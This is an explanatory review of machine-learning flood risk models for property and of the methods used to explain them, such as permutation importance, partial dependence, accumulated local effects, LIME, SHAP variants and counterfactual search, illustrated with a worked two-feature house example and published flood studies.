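# Interpretable machine learning for property flood risk: what explanation methods reveal and where they mislead

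## What is a property flood risk model, and what does it mean to explain one?

A property flood risk model is a computer program that estimates how likely a building or district is to suffer flood damage, or how costly that damage would be. Insurers use the estimates to set premiums, planners to decide where to allow building, and emergency managers to work out how much shelter a town may need. Engineers have long built such models from the physics of moving water. Many newer models use machine learning to find statistical patterns in records of past floods. These models are usually too large for anyone to read line by line, so researchers use additional methods to explain them, typically by reporting which inputs "drive" the estimates. The meaning of such a report depends on what the model estimates, how large an area each estimate covers, and what the researcher means by "drive".

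### The parts of flood risk

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, describes risk as the consequence of hazard, exposure and vulnerability interacting. For a one-storey house beside a stream, the hazard is the flood itself, including how deep the water gets at that spot and how often it floods. The exposure is the presence of a house of a certain value. The vulnerability is how easily water damages the house, which depends on the height of the ground floor, the type of foundation and whether the furnace sits in a crawlspace. There is little risk to property where a deep flood would cover only an empty field, or where a fragile house stands on a hilltop that may never flood.

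An owner who raises the floor changes only the house's vulnerability, since the stream still floods as often as before. Rahim, Al Assi and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of damage initiation points of depth-damage function on flood risk assessment*, calculated how much this reduces losses for one-storey houses in zones with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. For houses where damage starts once water rises to within two feet of the floor, as it would with equipment in a crawlspace, one extra foot of height cut the highest average annual loss in their simulations from 11.2% of the building's replacement cost to 2.0%.

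### Simulating floods and learning from them

A physics-based model follows the water. It starts from rainfall, river flow or a storm surge, simulates how the water spreads over the terrain, and arrives at a depth for each building. A depth-damage curve then converts that depth into a share of the building's value lost. Hazus, the loss-estimation software of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), works this way. FEMA's *Hazus Flood Model User Guidance* (2024) defines the hazard as a relation between each depth and the yearly chance of water exceeding it. Putting the two relations together gives an average annual loss:

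average annual loss = ∫ D(d(p)) dp, for p from 0 to 1

Here p is a yearly probability, d(p) is the flood depth exceeded with that probability, and D is the share of value lost at that depth. To calculate its payment, an insurer then applies the policy's coverage, deductible and limits to the damage (Blier-Wong, 2026, *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*).

The depth-damage curve is a weak point in this chain. *New insights into US flood vulnerability revealed from flood insurance big data* (Wing, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) compared the standard US curves with claims from the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), which FEMA runs. Of more than two million claims, 976,363 had all the data needed for the comparison. Among one-storey houses without basements, median damage from one foot of water above the floor was 11% of the building's value, but the middle half of claims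 ranged from 4% to 30%. At five feet, the middle half ranged from 19% to 90%. For Hurricane Ike in 2008, the regional curve gave total losses of $447 million, against $450 million in the records. The total was nearly right because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but the average error for single houses was $34,213, about three quarters of the average loss. FEMA warns in its guidance that Hazus gives no range or confidence level with its loss figures.

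A learned model estimates flooding from past records instead of simulating it. *Reconstructing Repetitive Flood Exposure Across 78 Events From 1996 to 2020* (2025) used this approach for eastern North Carolina, with a model trained on places that NFIP records marked as flooded or dry. One of the researchers explained the idea to the public radio station WFAE (2025) with the example of two neighbours who both live 100 metres from a stream and get the same rain. Only one has insurance, so only that house has a flood record, but the model infers that the other house probably flooded too.

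The two approaches overlap, since learned models often take physical quantities as inputs, but they differ in where the relation between input and damage comes from. In a simulation, an engineer wrote that relation down as an equation, which anyone can inspect. *FloodGenome* (Liu and Mostafavi, 2024) nonetheless criticizes physics-based models for limited interpretability, because they output depths with little account of how much each urban feature contributed. It instead trains a model on claims and then measures each feature's contribution. This produces a ranking of features, but the model learned the relations behind it from the claims, and some of them may have more to do with who bought insurance than with where water goes.

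### How a learned model works

The inputs to a learned model are called features, and the outcome it learns to predict is called its label. FloodGenome has ten features, including elevation, building age and height above nearest drainage (HAND), which is a place's height above the closest stream. Bowers (2024) used more than forty features, grouped into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, to predict NFIP claims caused by moisture-laden Pacific storms that reach California. Researchers fit a model to one part of the records, the training data, and check it on the rest, the test data. Liu and Mostafavi used 70% of their records for training and 30% for testing.

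Most models in this field consist of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as "Is HAND below two metres?" and then "Was the house built before 1975?". Each path ends in a group of similar training records, and the prediction is that group's average or most common outcome. The algorithm picks the questions that best separate damaged from undamaged cases.

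A random forest combines many such trees by averaging their predictions or taking a majority vote. Each tree is trained on its own random resample of the records and considers only a few randomly drawn features at each question, so the trees make different mistakes. *Improved Transferability of Data‐Driven Damage Models Through Sample Selection Bias Correction* notes that, because of the averaging, a forest that predicts an amount can never exceed the highest value in its training data. A forest trained on records without a catastrophic flood therefore cannot forecast catastrophic damage.

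Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors that the earlier trees left. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used software for this, and insurers already use boosted trees in pricing. A person can see how building age affects the result by reading one small tree, but not by reading several hundred.

Researchers mostly use one of two scores to judge a model that sorts cases into damaged and undamaged. One is ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen damaged case above a randomly chosen undamaged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. FloodGenome, which sorts districts into four risk levels and scores each level against the rest, reached 0.79 in Houston, 0.77 in Miami, 0.88 in New York and 0.93 in New Orleans.

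PR-AUC combines precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it catches. It matters most when damage is rare. Suppose 250 of 100,000 places have a claim, and a model catches 225 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only about 4% of its alarms are correct, because nearly 5,000 are false, yet this result looks excellent on a ROC plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead readers in this situation.

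Random guessing achieves a PR-AUC equal to the share of real cases in the data, so a low score can still be good when those cases are rare. In *DELUGE*, Kawakami, Cayan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict daily claims from rainfall flooding in the parts of the United States with the most such claims. About 0.25% of their cases had a claim, so guessing would score 0.0025. Their model scored 0.243, roughly a hundred times that, and tuned tree models given much the same information scored between 0.177 and 0.228. They tested on whole areas of 75 by 75 kilometres kept out of the training, which is harder than predicting for houses near those in the training data.

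### What "flood risk" refers to

A learned model's "flood risk" is whatever its label measures. For the house by the stream, three common labels give three different meanings.

| Label | What a high score means | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim filed | Someone there is likely to make an insurance claim | Damage to uninsured houses; the size of the loss |
| Damage ratio or loss ratio | Damage, if it happens, will take a large share of the building's value or insured value | How often water arrives |
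| Mapped flood extent | Water is likely to reach the site | Whether the water does any harm |

*From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) predicts the loss ratio with a model trained only on NFIP claims with a positive loss, so its data leave out properties that never claimed. The model could score a fragile house that floods once a century higher than a sturdy one that floods every few years. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* instead measures hazard and exposure, without vulnerability. It counted the building footprints inside a map of Hurricane Florence's flooding in one North Carolina county, which a random forest had produced from radar images. Even with a single label, the result depends on whether one counts cases or dollars. The 0.1% of cases that Kawakami and colleagues' model ranked highest held 19% of the cases with claims but 62% of the dollars.

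The meaning of a prediction also depends on the unit being scored. Some models score single buildings. FloodGenome scores census block groups, which are small statistical areas, by combining the number of damaged buildings in each with their average damage ratio. Other models score grid squares. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (2026) uses a boosted-tree model as its benchmark, which assigns 500-metre squares around Houston to one of three damage levels.

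Averages over an area can hide large differences within it. In the Army Corps of Engineers district that covers North Carolina, Wing and colleagues found that one foot of water caused average damage of 16%, while the averages for single zip codes ranged from 1% to 87%. The same problem affects explanations. In a block-group model, "building age" describes the typical building in the block group, so a finding that age matters is about older neighbourhoods and may not apply to an old house on a street of new ones.

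### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a local explanation accounts for one prediction. FloodGenome's ranking of its ten features is global. A homeowner who asks why the model rates their house as high risk needs a local explanation. The two can disagree without either being wrong. For example, distance to the coast may matter greatly across a metropolitan area but hardly at all for a house 60 kilometres inland.

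Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for the output of a finished model. SHAP, the most common such method in this field, divides a prediction among the features. An inherently interpretable model doesn't need a separate method because people can read its parameters or curves directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reserves the word "interpretability" for how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Flood studies often use the word more loosely. Liu and Mostafavi call FloodGenome interpretable, but it is a random forest with SHAP applied afterwards, so its explanations are post-hoc under the stricter definition.

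Kawakami and colleagues tried to make their network readable by design. The part that handles rainfall and soil moisture has parameters with a physical meaning, such as how many hours after a downpour its influence on claims peaks at a given place. Replacing that part with standard opaque designs hardly changed the network's accuracy. However, only the weather part is readable, because the building features still pass through ordinary neural network layers. The readable parameters also describe how a place responds to rain, but not why the model predicts a claim there on a given day.

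### Three meanings of "driver"

Suppose the older houses in a town have lower floors, and the low floors alone account for their extra damage. Suppose also that a model's inputs include each building's age but not its floor height. Three questions about "drivers" then have three different answers.

The model uses a building's age, so editing the age entry changes its estimate, but floor height cannot affect it. Both age and floor height predict damage in this town, and an insurer could use either to help estimate likely losses. Of the two, only floor height causes damage, since raising the floor would keep water out and correcting a wrong construction date would not.

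Explanation methods can show which features a model uses or which features help predict the outcome. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model of five-year mortality on four features, including waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. They then applied two versions of the same attribution method. One gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it. The other gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend both results. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that is true to the bank's model, while a biologist looking for genes worth testing wants one that is true to the data.

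Neither version establishes a cause. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, write the causal question as a difference between two averages:

Δ = E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]

Y is the outcome and X is a feature on a standardised scale. The term "do" means that someone sets the feature to that value, whereas an ordinary prediction only observes cases that happen to have it. In small simulated examples, Flaxman and colleagues show that a feature can predict the outcome well without causing it, and can cause the outcome while adding little to the prediction. A consequence of the outcome can be a strong predictor. Permits for flood repairs, for example, would predict flood damage very well, but refusing to issue them would not prevent any damage. A cause can also look unimportant when the model already includes a later step in the causal chain. Paving upstream sends more water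 down to the house, but a model that includes the water depth at the door gains little from data on the paving and may rank it near the bottom.

The word "driver" can mean something a model uses, something that predicts damage, or something that causes it. "Shape", the verb Liu and Mostafavi use for what their features do to flood risk, is equally ambiguous. Each meaning requires different evidence. An analyst can find out what a model uses by changing its inputs and watching the output, and what predicts damage by testing the model on records not used to train it. Causes are harder to establish. Flaxman and colleagues trained a system to estimate causal effects from ordinary tables of data. On simulated linear data, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95, but the correlation fell to 0.74 when the simulation included hidden common causes. Flood records have many possible hidden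 causes of this kind, such as unmapped storm drains and unreported repairs.

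## How do explanation methods arrive at their numbers?

Each explanation method measures something different about a model, so two methods can give different numbers for the same prediction. For example, suppose a model predicts a house's damage ratio from two yes-or-no features: whether the house stands on low ground and whether it is near a channel.

| Predicted damage ratio | Away from a channel | Near a channel |
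|---|---|---|
| High ground | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Low ground | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Suppose for now that the four types of house are equally common, so the average prediction is 0.225. Low ground adds 0.10 to the prediction for a house away from a channel but 0.30 for a house near one. The two features therefore interact, and the methods differ partly in how they treat that interaction.

### Permutation importance

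Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature stops carrying any information. LMU Munich's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of lecture slides, credits the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced it in 2001 for random forests. It works for any model. An analyst measures the model's error on test data, shuffles one feature's values among the houses, and measures the error again. The analyst repeats the shuffle m times and averages the increase:

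importance of feature j = (1/m) Σₖ [error after shuffle k − original error]

After the shuffle, half the houses still have "low ground" in their records, but the entries have been reassigned at random, so about half the houses have a changed entry. If the example model is perfectly accurate, its error, measured as the average squared difference, starts at zero. A changed entry shifts the prediction by 0.10 for a house away from a channel and by 0.30 for a house near one, so the error rises to 0.025. The same calculation for "near a channel" gives 0.036, which makes it the more important feature.

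These scores describe the whole dataset. They don't show whether low ground raises or lowers the prediction, or why a particular house scored 0.50. They also apply to only one model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) warn in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that a variable can be important in one accurate model and unimportant in another. The method also tends to rate correlated features higher, according to LMU Munich's course page *Feature Importance*. Shuffling one of these features creates houses unlike any in the training data, and the model may make large errors on them.

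Tree software often reports a different score, usually called gain or impurity importance. It adds up how much the fit improved each time the algorithm split the data on a feature while building the trees. Permutation importance, by contrast, tests the finished model.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. For each value x of the feature, the analyst gives that value to every house, leaves the other features as recorded, and averages the predictions:

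PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, other features of house i)

Here f is the model and n is the number of houses. The average prediction is 0.125 with every house on high ground and 0.325 with every house on low ground, so the plot rises by 0.20. The plot for nearness to a channel rises from 0.10 to 0.35.

The 0.20 response to low ground is the midpoint of 0.10 and 0.30, and no house in the example responds by that amount. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each house and would show both responses. Dankers, Kronseder and Wagner point out in *Introduction to Feature Importance* that neither plot measures how much a feature contributes to a model's predictive power. A feature can have a steep curve but rarely vary, and so hardly affect overall accuracy.

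Partial dependence becomes unreliable when features are strongly related. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, warns that the plot then requires predictions far outside the range of the training data. In a flood model, this could mean predicting the risk for a riverside house on a hilltop. Averaging predictions only over houses that have each value of the feature avoids such impossible cases, but it mixes in the effects of every related feature.

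Accumulated local effects avoid both problems by moving each house only a short distance. The analyst cuts the feature's range into short intervals. For every house in an interval, the analyst compares the prediction at the interval's upper edge with the prediction at its lower edge, keeping the house's other features as they are. The plot adds up the average differences from one interval to the next:

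ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(upper edge of k, other features of house i) − f(lower edge of k, other features of house i)] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to x, the inner sum covers the nₖ houses in interval k, and the constant centres the curve on zero.

A yes-or-no feature can't be divided into short steps, so the example needs ground height in metres. Suppose low ground is 0 metres above the channel and high ground is 2 metres above it, and the prediction falls in a straight line between them, from 0.50 to 0.20 for houses near a channel and from 0.15 to 0.05 for houses away from one. Suppose also that the lower half of the houses, those below 1 metre, are all near a channel and the upper half are all away from one.

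Partial dependence falls by 0.10 per metre because it averages houses near channels and houses away from them at every height. The accumulated effect falls by 0.15 in the first metre, where the houses are near channels, and by 0.05 in the second. Averaging the real houses at each height would show a total fall of 0.45, but 0.25 of that is a drop at 1 metre caused by leaving the channel, not by height. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Apley, 2025) extends accumulated effects from plots to importance scores.

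### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) shows how a model's prediction for one house responds to changes in that house's features. As Li (2025) describes in *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, LIME generates altered versions of the house, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the results. It gives more weight to versions closer to the original. The regression's coefficients serve as the explanation.

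Li warns that the results can depend heavily on what counts as close. The 0.50 house has only four possible versions, including the house itself. If all four count equally, the coefficients are 0.20 for low ground and 0.25 for the channel. If each changed feature divides a version's weight by four, they become 0.26 and 0.31, although neither the house nor the model has changed. The regression can also miss the prediction it is supposed to explain. With equal weights, it gives this house 0.45 instead of 0.50.

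A variant for maps, called GLIME, defines neighbourhoods by geography, for example by fitting one local model per state. Li notes that someone still has to choose the boundaries and that the choice affects the result.

### The Shapley formula

SHAP starts from a baseline, which is the average prediction over a comparison group, and divides the gap between that baseline and one prediction among the features. It applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members. For every set of features S, the analyst needs a value v(S), the prediction to expect when only the features in S are known. The share of feature i is then

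φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i becomes known. The weights have the same effect as revealing the features in every possible order and averaging the changes.

For the 0.50 house, with all four types as the comparison group, the values are:

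- nothing known: 0.225
- only low ground known: 0.325, the average of 0.15 and 0.50
- only the channel known: 0.35, the average of 0.20 and 0.50
- both known: 0.50

Revealing low ground raises the expected prediction by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.15 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.125. Revealing the channel adds 0.125 if it comes first and 0.175 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.15. The two SHAP values add up to the whole gap of 0.275.

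Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four requirements, called axioms. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) restates them. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total. Symmetry means that members who make identical contributions get equal shares. The dummy axiom means that a member who contributes nothing gets nothing. Additivity means that a member's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each game.

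In the example, these axioms allow only one answer. Low ground alone adds 0.10, the channel alone adds 0.125, and having both adds a further 0.05. Additivity lets an analyst divide each amount separately. The dummy axiom assigns all of the 0.10 to low ground and all of the 0.125 to the channel. Symmetry and efficiency split the remaining 0.05 equally, which again gives 0.125 for low ground and 0.15 for the channel. SHAP software can report the shared 0.05 separately as an interaction.

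Additivity also means that if a random forest averages its trees' predictions, its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values. For models with several outputs, Biccari and colleagues proved that any rule satisfying the axioms must explain each output separately. A model that gives a district a probability for each of four risk levels therefore needs four sets of SHAP values.

To rank features over a whole dataset, researchers usually average each feature's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. Across the four types of house, this gives 0.10 for low ground and 0.125 for the channel. Permutation importance ranks them in the same order, but these averages measure how far each feature moves the predictions, so a feature can rank high by moving them a long way in the wrong direction.

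Li points out that a SHAP value, unlike a slope, can be positive where the prediction falls as the feature rises, if the feature's value is below average. For example, a house unusually close to the level of the nearest stream would have a positive SHAP value for HAND, even though more height lowers the prediction.

### Choosing the baseline

The shares depend on the houses in the comparison group, as the 0.50 house shows.

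| Comparison group | Baseline | Low ground | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types, equally common | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Houses near channels, half of them on low ground | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| One house on high ground away from a channel | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The channel's share falls to zero in the second row because every house in that group is near a channel, so nearness cannot explain why this one differs from the rest. The model still uses the feature, and moving the house away from the channel would still cut its prediction to 0.15. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats all such results as valid relative to their baselines, because each is based on a different comparison. A city planner might want the first row, while a resident of a riverside street might want the second. Readers can't tell which comparison a SHAP chart shows unless it names the comparison group.

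### When features occur together

In many towns, the low ground is where the channels are. Suppose now that half the houses have both features and half have neither. The baseline becomes 0.275, the average of 0.50 and 0.05. To calculate the shares, the analyst must decide what it means for a feature to be unknown, and there are two common choices:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

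Here x_S stands for the house's known features, and E is an average over the comparison group. Marginal SHAP holds the known features fixed and draws the others from any house in the group, while conditional SHAP draws the others only from houses that share the known features.

When only low ground is known, marginal SHAP takes the equally weighted average of the predictions for low ground near a channel (0.50) and away from one (0.15), although this town has no low-ground houses away from a channel. It also uses the 0.20 prediction for a house on high ground near a channel, which doesn't exist here either. The resulting shares are 0.10 for low ground and 0.125 for the channel.

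Conditional SHAP uses only the town's real houses. In those houses, knowing one feature's value is enough to know the other's, so the first feature added raises the expected prediction from 0.275 to 0.50 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets half of the 0.225 increase, or 0.1125.

Conditional SHAP can therefore credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a new model uses only ground height and predicts 0.50 on low ground and 0.05 on high ground. Its predictions match the old model's for every house in town. Conditional SHAP again gives each feature 0.1125, so half the credit goes to the channel, which the new model does not use. Marginal SHAP gives low ground 0.225 and the channel zero.

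Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example of this kind to argue that marginal SHAP is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To measure one input's effect, an analyst should set that input and leave the others at their usual mix of values. Conditioning on the input also changes the likely values of the others, which mixes in their effects.

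The problem also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an analyst could wrongly conclude that a model relies on a characteristic it was supposed to ignore.

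Conditional SHAP is also hard to calculate. Its simplest version averages the model's predictions over the records that exactly match the house's known features. If no other house has exactly the same elevation, building age or distance to the coast, knowing any one of these features leaves the house itself as the only match. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then receives an equal share, regardless of the model. Analysts can include near matches instead, but the shares then depend on how close a match must be.

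Chen and colleagues defend both versions and tested them. In data on personal loans, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to the average one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much faster than following the conditional one. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit to genes related to the ones the model used. They also argue that crediting an unused feature can help reveal when a model relies on a stand-in for something its makers left out. In flood work, the marginal version therefore suits explaining an estimate to a policyholder, and the conditional version suits searching for possible causes of damage.

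SHAP software calls the marginal version "interventional", which can sound like a claim about real causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that the intervention is on the model's inputs and ignores how features affect each other in the real world, and it proposes a version that includes those effects. If we assume that the channel carved out the low ground, so that creating a channel would lower the ground but not the reverse, the channel gets 0.20 and low ground gets 0.025. The analyst has to get that causal knowledge from elsewhere, because the model's predictions and the list of houses are the same as before.

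### TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula needs a value for every set of features. Ten features, as in FloodGenome, have 1,024 sets, and forty have more than a trillion. KernelSHAP avoids evaluating every set by sampling some of them and fitting a weighted regression, much as LIME does. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients exactly equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every set. KernelSHAP works with any model, but a sample gives only an estimate.

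TreeSHAP gives exact answers for decision trees by using their structure. Where a tree's question concerns a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the house. Where the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages them:

E[node] = (N_left / N_node) × E[left branch] + (N_right / N_node) × E[right branch]

N is the number of training records that reached each point in the tree. Suppose a tree splits first on low ground and then on nearness to the channel, and was trained on equal numbers of all four types. If we know only that a property is near the channel, the algorithm follows both branches of the first split and the "near" branch of the second. It then averages the resulting values, 0.20 and 0.50, to get 0.35, as before.

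TreeSHAP handles all the sets in a single pass through each tree instead of processing each set separately. Its running time is proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with L endpoints each and a depth of D. For 500 trees with 64 endpoints each and a depth of six, that product is about 1.2 million. TreeSHAP is also consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set as before, the feature's score does not fall. Gain importance does not meet this requirement.

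The version that averages by training counts is called "tree-path-dependent". It approximates conditional SHAP, but its results can depend on the order of a tree's splits. In the example town where the features occur together, a few exceptional houses could let the tree learn all four predictions while hardly changing the averages. If the tree splits on low ground first, the house with a prediction of 0.50 gets about 0.19 for low ground and 0.04 for the channel. If it splits on the channel first, the same house gets about 0.03 for low ground and 0.20 for the channel, even though the two trees make the same prediction for every possible house. Marginal TreeSHAP, which uses a separate background dataset instead of the training counts, gives the same shares for both trees.

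Analysts can switch between these versions without noticing. Since release 0.47, the Python package SHAP uses the marginal version by default if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise, according to its documentation. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background records. A flood study that reports only "TreeSHAP" could have used either version.

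The units of SHAP values can mislead readers too. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a claim was filed, by default the package explains XGBoost's output in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a claim). A SHAP value of 0.7 on that scale would raise a probability of 5% to about 10%, but a probability of 50% to about 67%. The package can explain probabilities directly, though only in its marginal version.

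### A local baseline for Beijing

When a flood model covers a large area, an explanation method can compare a mountain village with the whole region or with other mountain villages. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed a method for the second comparison in *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*. They studied 779 communities in two Beijing districts hit by the extreme rainstorm of July 2023. Their outcome was perceived resilience, a score built from residents' records, so the results describe how well residents felt their communities coped rather than property damage.

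Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate random forest for each community, using its 50 nearest neighbours and giving closer ones more weight. These local forests explained 74% of the variation in scores, compared with 30% for one forest covering both districts. Ordinary TreeSHAP would drop the geographic weights when explaining such a model, because it averages branches by plain record counts. The new method puts them back. The baseline for a community at location u becomes

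local baseline = Σₖ w̃ₖ(u) F_u(xₖ)

where F_u is the forest for that location, xₖ holds the features of community k, and w̃ₖ(u) is community k's weight, with all the weights adding up to one. The method makes the same substitution at every branch, replacing each count with the total weight of the records that reached it. The SHAP values still add up exactly, but to the gap between the prediction and the local baseline. One semi-mountainous community had a predicted score of 18.33 and a baseline of 19.10, so its SHAP values add up to −0.77. A community deep in the mountains had a prediction of 17.42 and a baseline of 18.55, a gap of −1.13.

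Zhao and colleagues say that global SHAP had inflated the values of high-resilience communities and that the local version removed the inflation, but their main text doesn't report how much the attributions changed. Their headline figure is a 66.2% decline in Moran's I, a statistic for how closely neighbouring places resemble each other. The decline is from the original features to their local SHAP values, not from global to local SHAP. For paved and other impervious surfaces, Moran's I was 0.54 for the feature itself and 0.09 for its SHAP values.

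Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the same resource works differently from place to place. However, a local baseline would produce some of the decline by itself, because it removes whatever neighbouring communities share. Calculating Moran's I for global SHAP values from the same forests would separate the two explanations. Interviews with 12 officials and residents broadly supported the local results, but did not test whether global results would have matched their accounts less well.

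For property risk, a local baseline can hide the hazard that a whole neighbourhood shares. If every house around the 0.50 house is near a channel, the channel's share drops to zero, as in the second row of the baseline table. A local baseline helps to explain why this house scores worse than the one next door, but a buyer deciding whether to move to the neighbourhood at all would need a wider comparison.

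Li describes another way to bring location into the calculation. GeoShapley treats a place's coordinates as a single feature and splits the prediction into four parts:

prediction = baseline + effect of location + effects of the other features + interactions between location and those features

In a flood model, the interaction part could show that building age changes the prediction more in one district than in another. The location part would include the effects of whatever the other features miss, such as an unmapped drain, but it could not identify the cause.

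### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to a house's features that would bring its prediction into a target range. *From Explaining to Enabling* writes this as a minimisation problem:

minimise over x′: loss(h(x′), Y′) + C × distance(x′, x)

Here x is the original house, x′ is the altered version, h is the model and Y′ is the target range. The loss is zero if the new prediction falls inside the range, and otherwise equals the gap between the prediction and the nearest value in the range. The constant C sets how heavily the search penalizes large changes. The distance between x and x′ often has to combine numbers, such as elevation, with categories, such as foundation type.

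Suppose the target for the 0.50 house is a damage ratio of 0.20 or less. Changing "low ground" to "high ground" gives 0.20, and changing "near" to "away" gives 0.15. Either change alone is enough, so the search returns whichever is smaller under its distance measure. Changing both would lower the prediction to 0.05, but the target doesn't require it. SHAP values don't give the effects of these changes. The channel's SHAP value is 0.15, but the prediction would fall by 0.35 if the house were away from the channel.

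*From Explaining to Enabling* compares four search strategies, and in the town where the two features always occur together they can give different answers:

- WhatIf returns the closest real records that meet the target. The only candidates here are houses with neither feature, so it would change both.
- NICE starts from a nearby record that meets the target and copies its values into the original house one at a time. It could stop after one change, at a type of house that the town doesn't have.
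- MOC uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates. It looks for versions that meet the target, change little, and resemble real records, and it can propose combinations that appear nowhere in the data.
- DiCE looks for several answers that differ from one another, so it might return both single changes.

A counterfactual search meant for owners must also lock the features they cannot change, such as ground elevation. The counterfactual describes how the model's prediction would change. Because the search uses associations the model has learned, a change that lowers the predicted damage ratio may not reduce the real damage.

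## What do the explanations say drives flood damage to property?

The factors that rank highest in published explanations depend on what the model predicts. Rainfall ranks highest in models that predict whether a storm will cause insurance claims. In models that predict how badly water damaged a house, the top factors are the depth or duration of the water and the size of the house. Models that predict which land floods rely mostly on terrain.

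### Which storms lead to claims

*Uncovering Drivers of Atmospheric River Flood Damage using Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bowers, Serafin and Baker, 2024) studied atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that cause most serious flooding in California. Bowers and colleagues trained four random forests to predict whether a storm would lead to NFIP claims in a particular place. Two models covered the whole state by county, and two covered Sacramento County by census tract, a neighbourhood-sized statistical area. At each scale, one model used records from 1981 to 2021 and the other used only records from 2009 onwards. A single claim counted as damage in a tract, while the number of claims required in a county rose with its number of policies.

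Hazard features accounted for about 70% of the total SHAP credit, vulnerability for about 20% and exposure for about 10%. Exposure and vulnerability had a larger share in the statewide model for 1981–2021 than in the other models, up to a third combined according to Bowers and colleagues. Total rainfall and the storm's peak flow of water vapour were the top two features in every model.

Accumulated local effects showed that, in the longer statewide model, the predicted chance of claims rose with storm rainfall up to about 75 mm, roughly 15% of California's yearly average, and then levelled off. Storm duration had a similar threshold at about 30 hours. More rain may still make the damage worse, but the label can't show this because it only records whether a county reached a minimum level of claims.

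The 75 mm threshold also needs care if used as a warning level. Only about 5% of the statewide records involved damage, so Bowers and colleagues balanced the training data by adding synthetic damaging storms and removing harmless ones. A model trained this way overstates the chance of damage unless its output is adjusted for the original damage rate. If balancing changed only the share of damaging storms, a predicted 50% chance of damage would correspond to a real chance of about 5%. The curve shows where extra rain stops changing the prediction, and that may be well below the rainfall at which a claim becomes more likely than not.

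The effect of some factors on the predictions also depended on the strength of the storm. The number of homes in a county made a clear difference to the predicted chance of claims in the weakest category of storm, but hardly any in the strongest, because such storms almost always cause some damage. Another factor was the Community Rating System, which gives insurance discounts in places that reduce their flood risk. Its scores run from 10, for places that don't take part, to 1, the best. Improving a score from 5 to 4 or better lowered the predicted chance of claims most in the strongest storms. However, Sacramento was the only county in California with a score that good, so the model could not separate the benefit from Sacramento's other characteristics.

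The structure of the data favours hazard features. Rainfall differs from storm to storm, while the housing and income features change at most once a year, so only the weather can explain why one January storm led to claims and the next did not. Random forests also tend to split on features with more variation, as Bowers and colleagues point out. The 70% share therefore doesn't mean that housing and preparation have little effect on a county's flood damage over the years.

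More recent work has asked a similar question about individual buildings. In *Contributions of geolocated weather and building related data for insurance assessment*, Moriah, Vermet and colleagues (2026) used records from a French home insurer with about 968,000 policyholders and 10,800 flood claims between 2014 and 2022. They started with ordinary policy information, added one group of features at a time, and measured how much each group improved the model, rather than dividing a finished model's predictions among its features.

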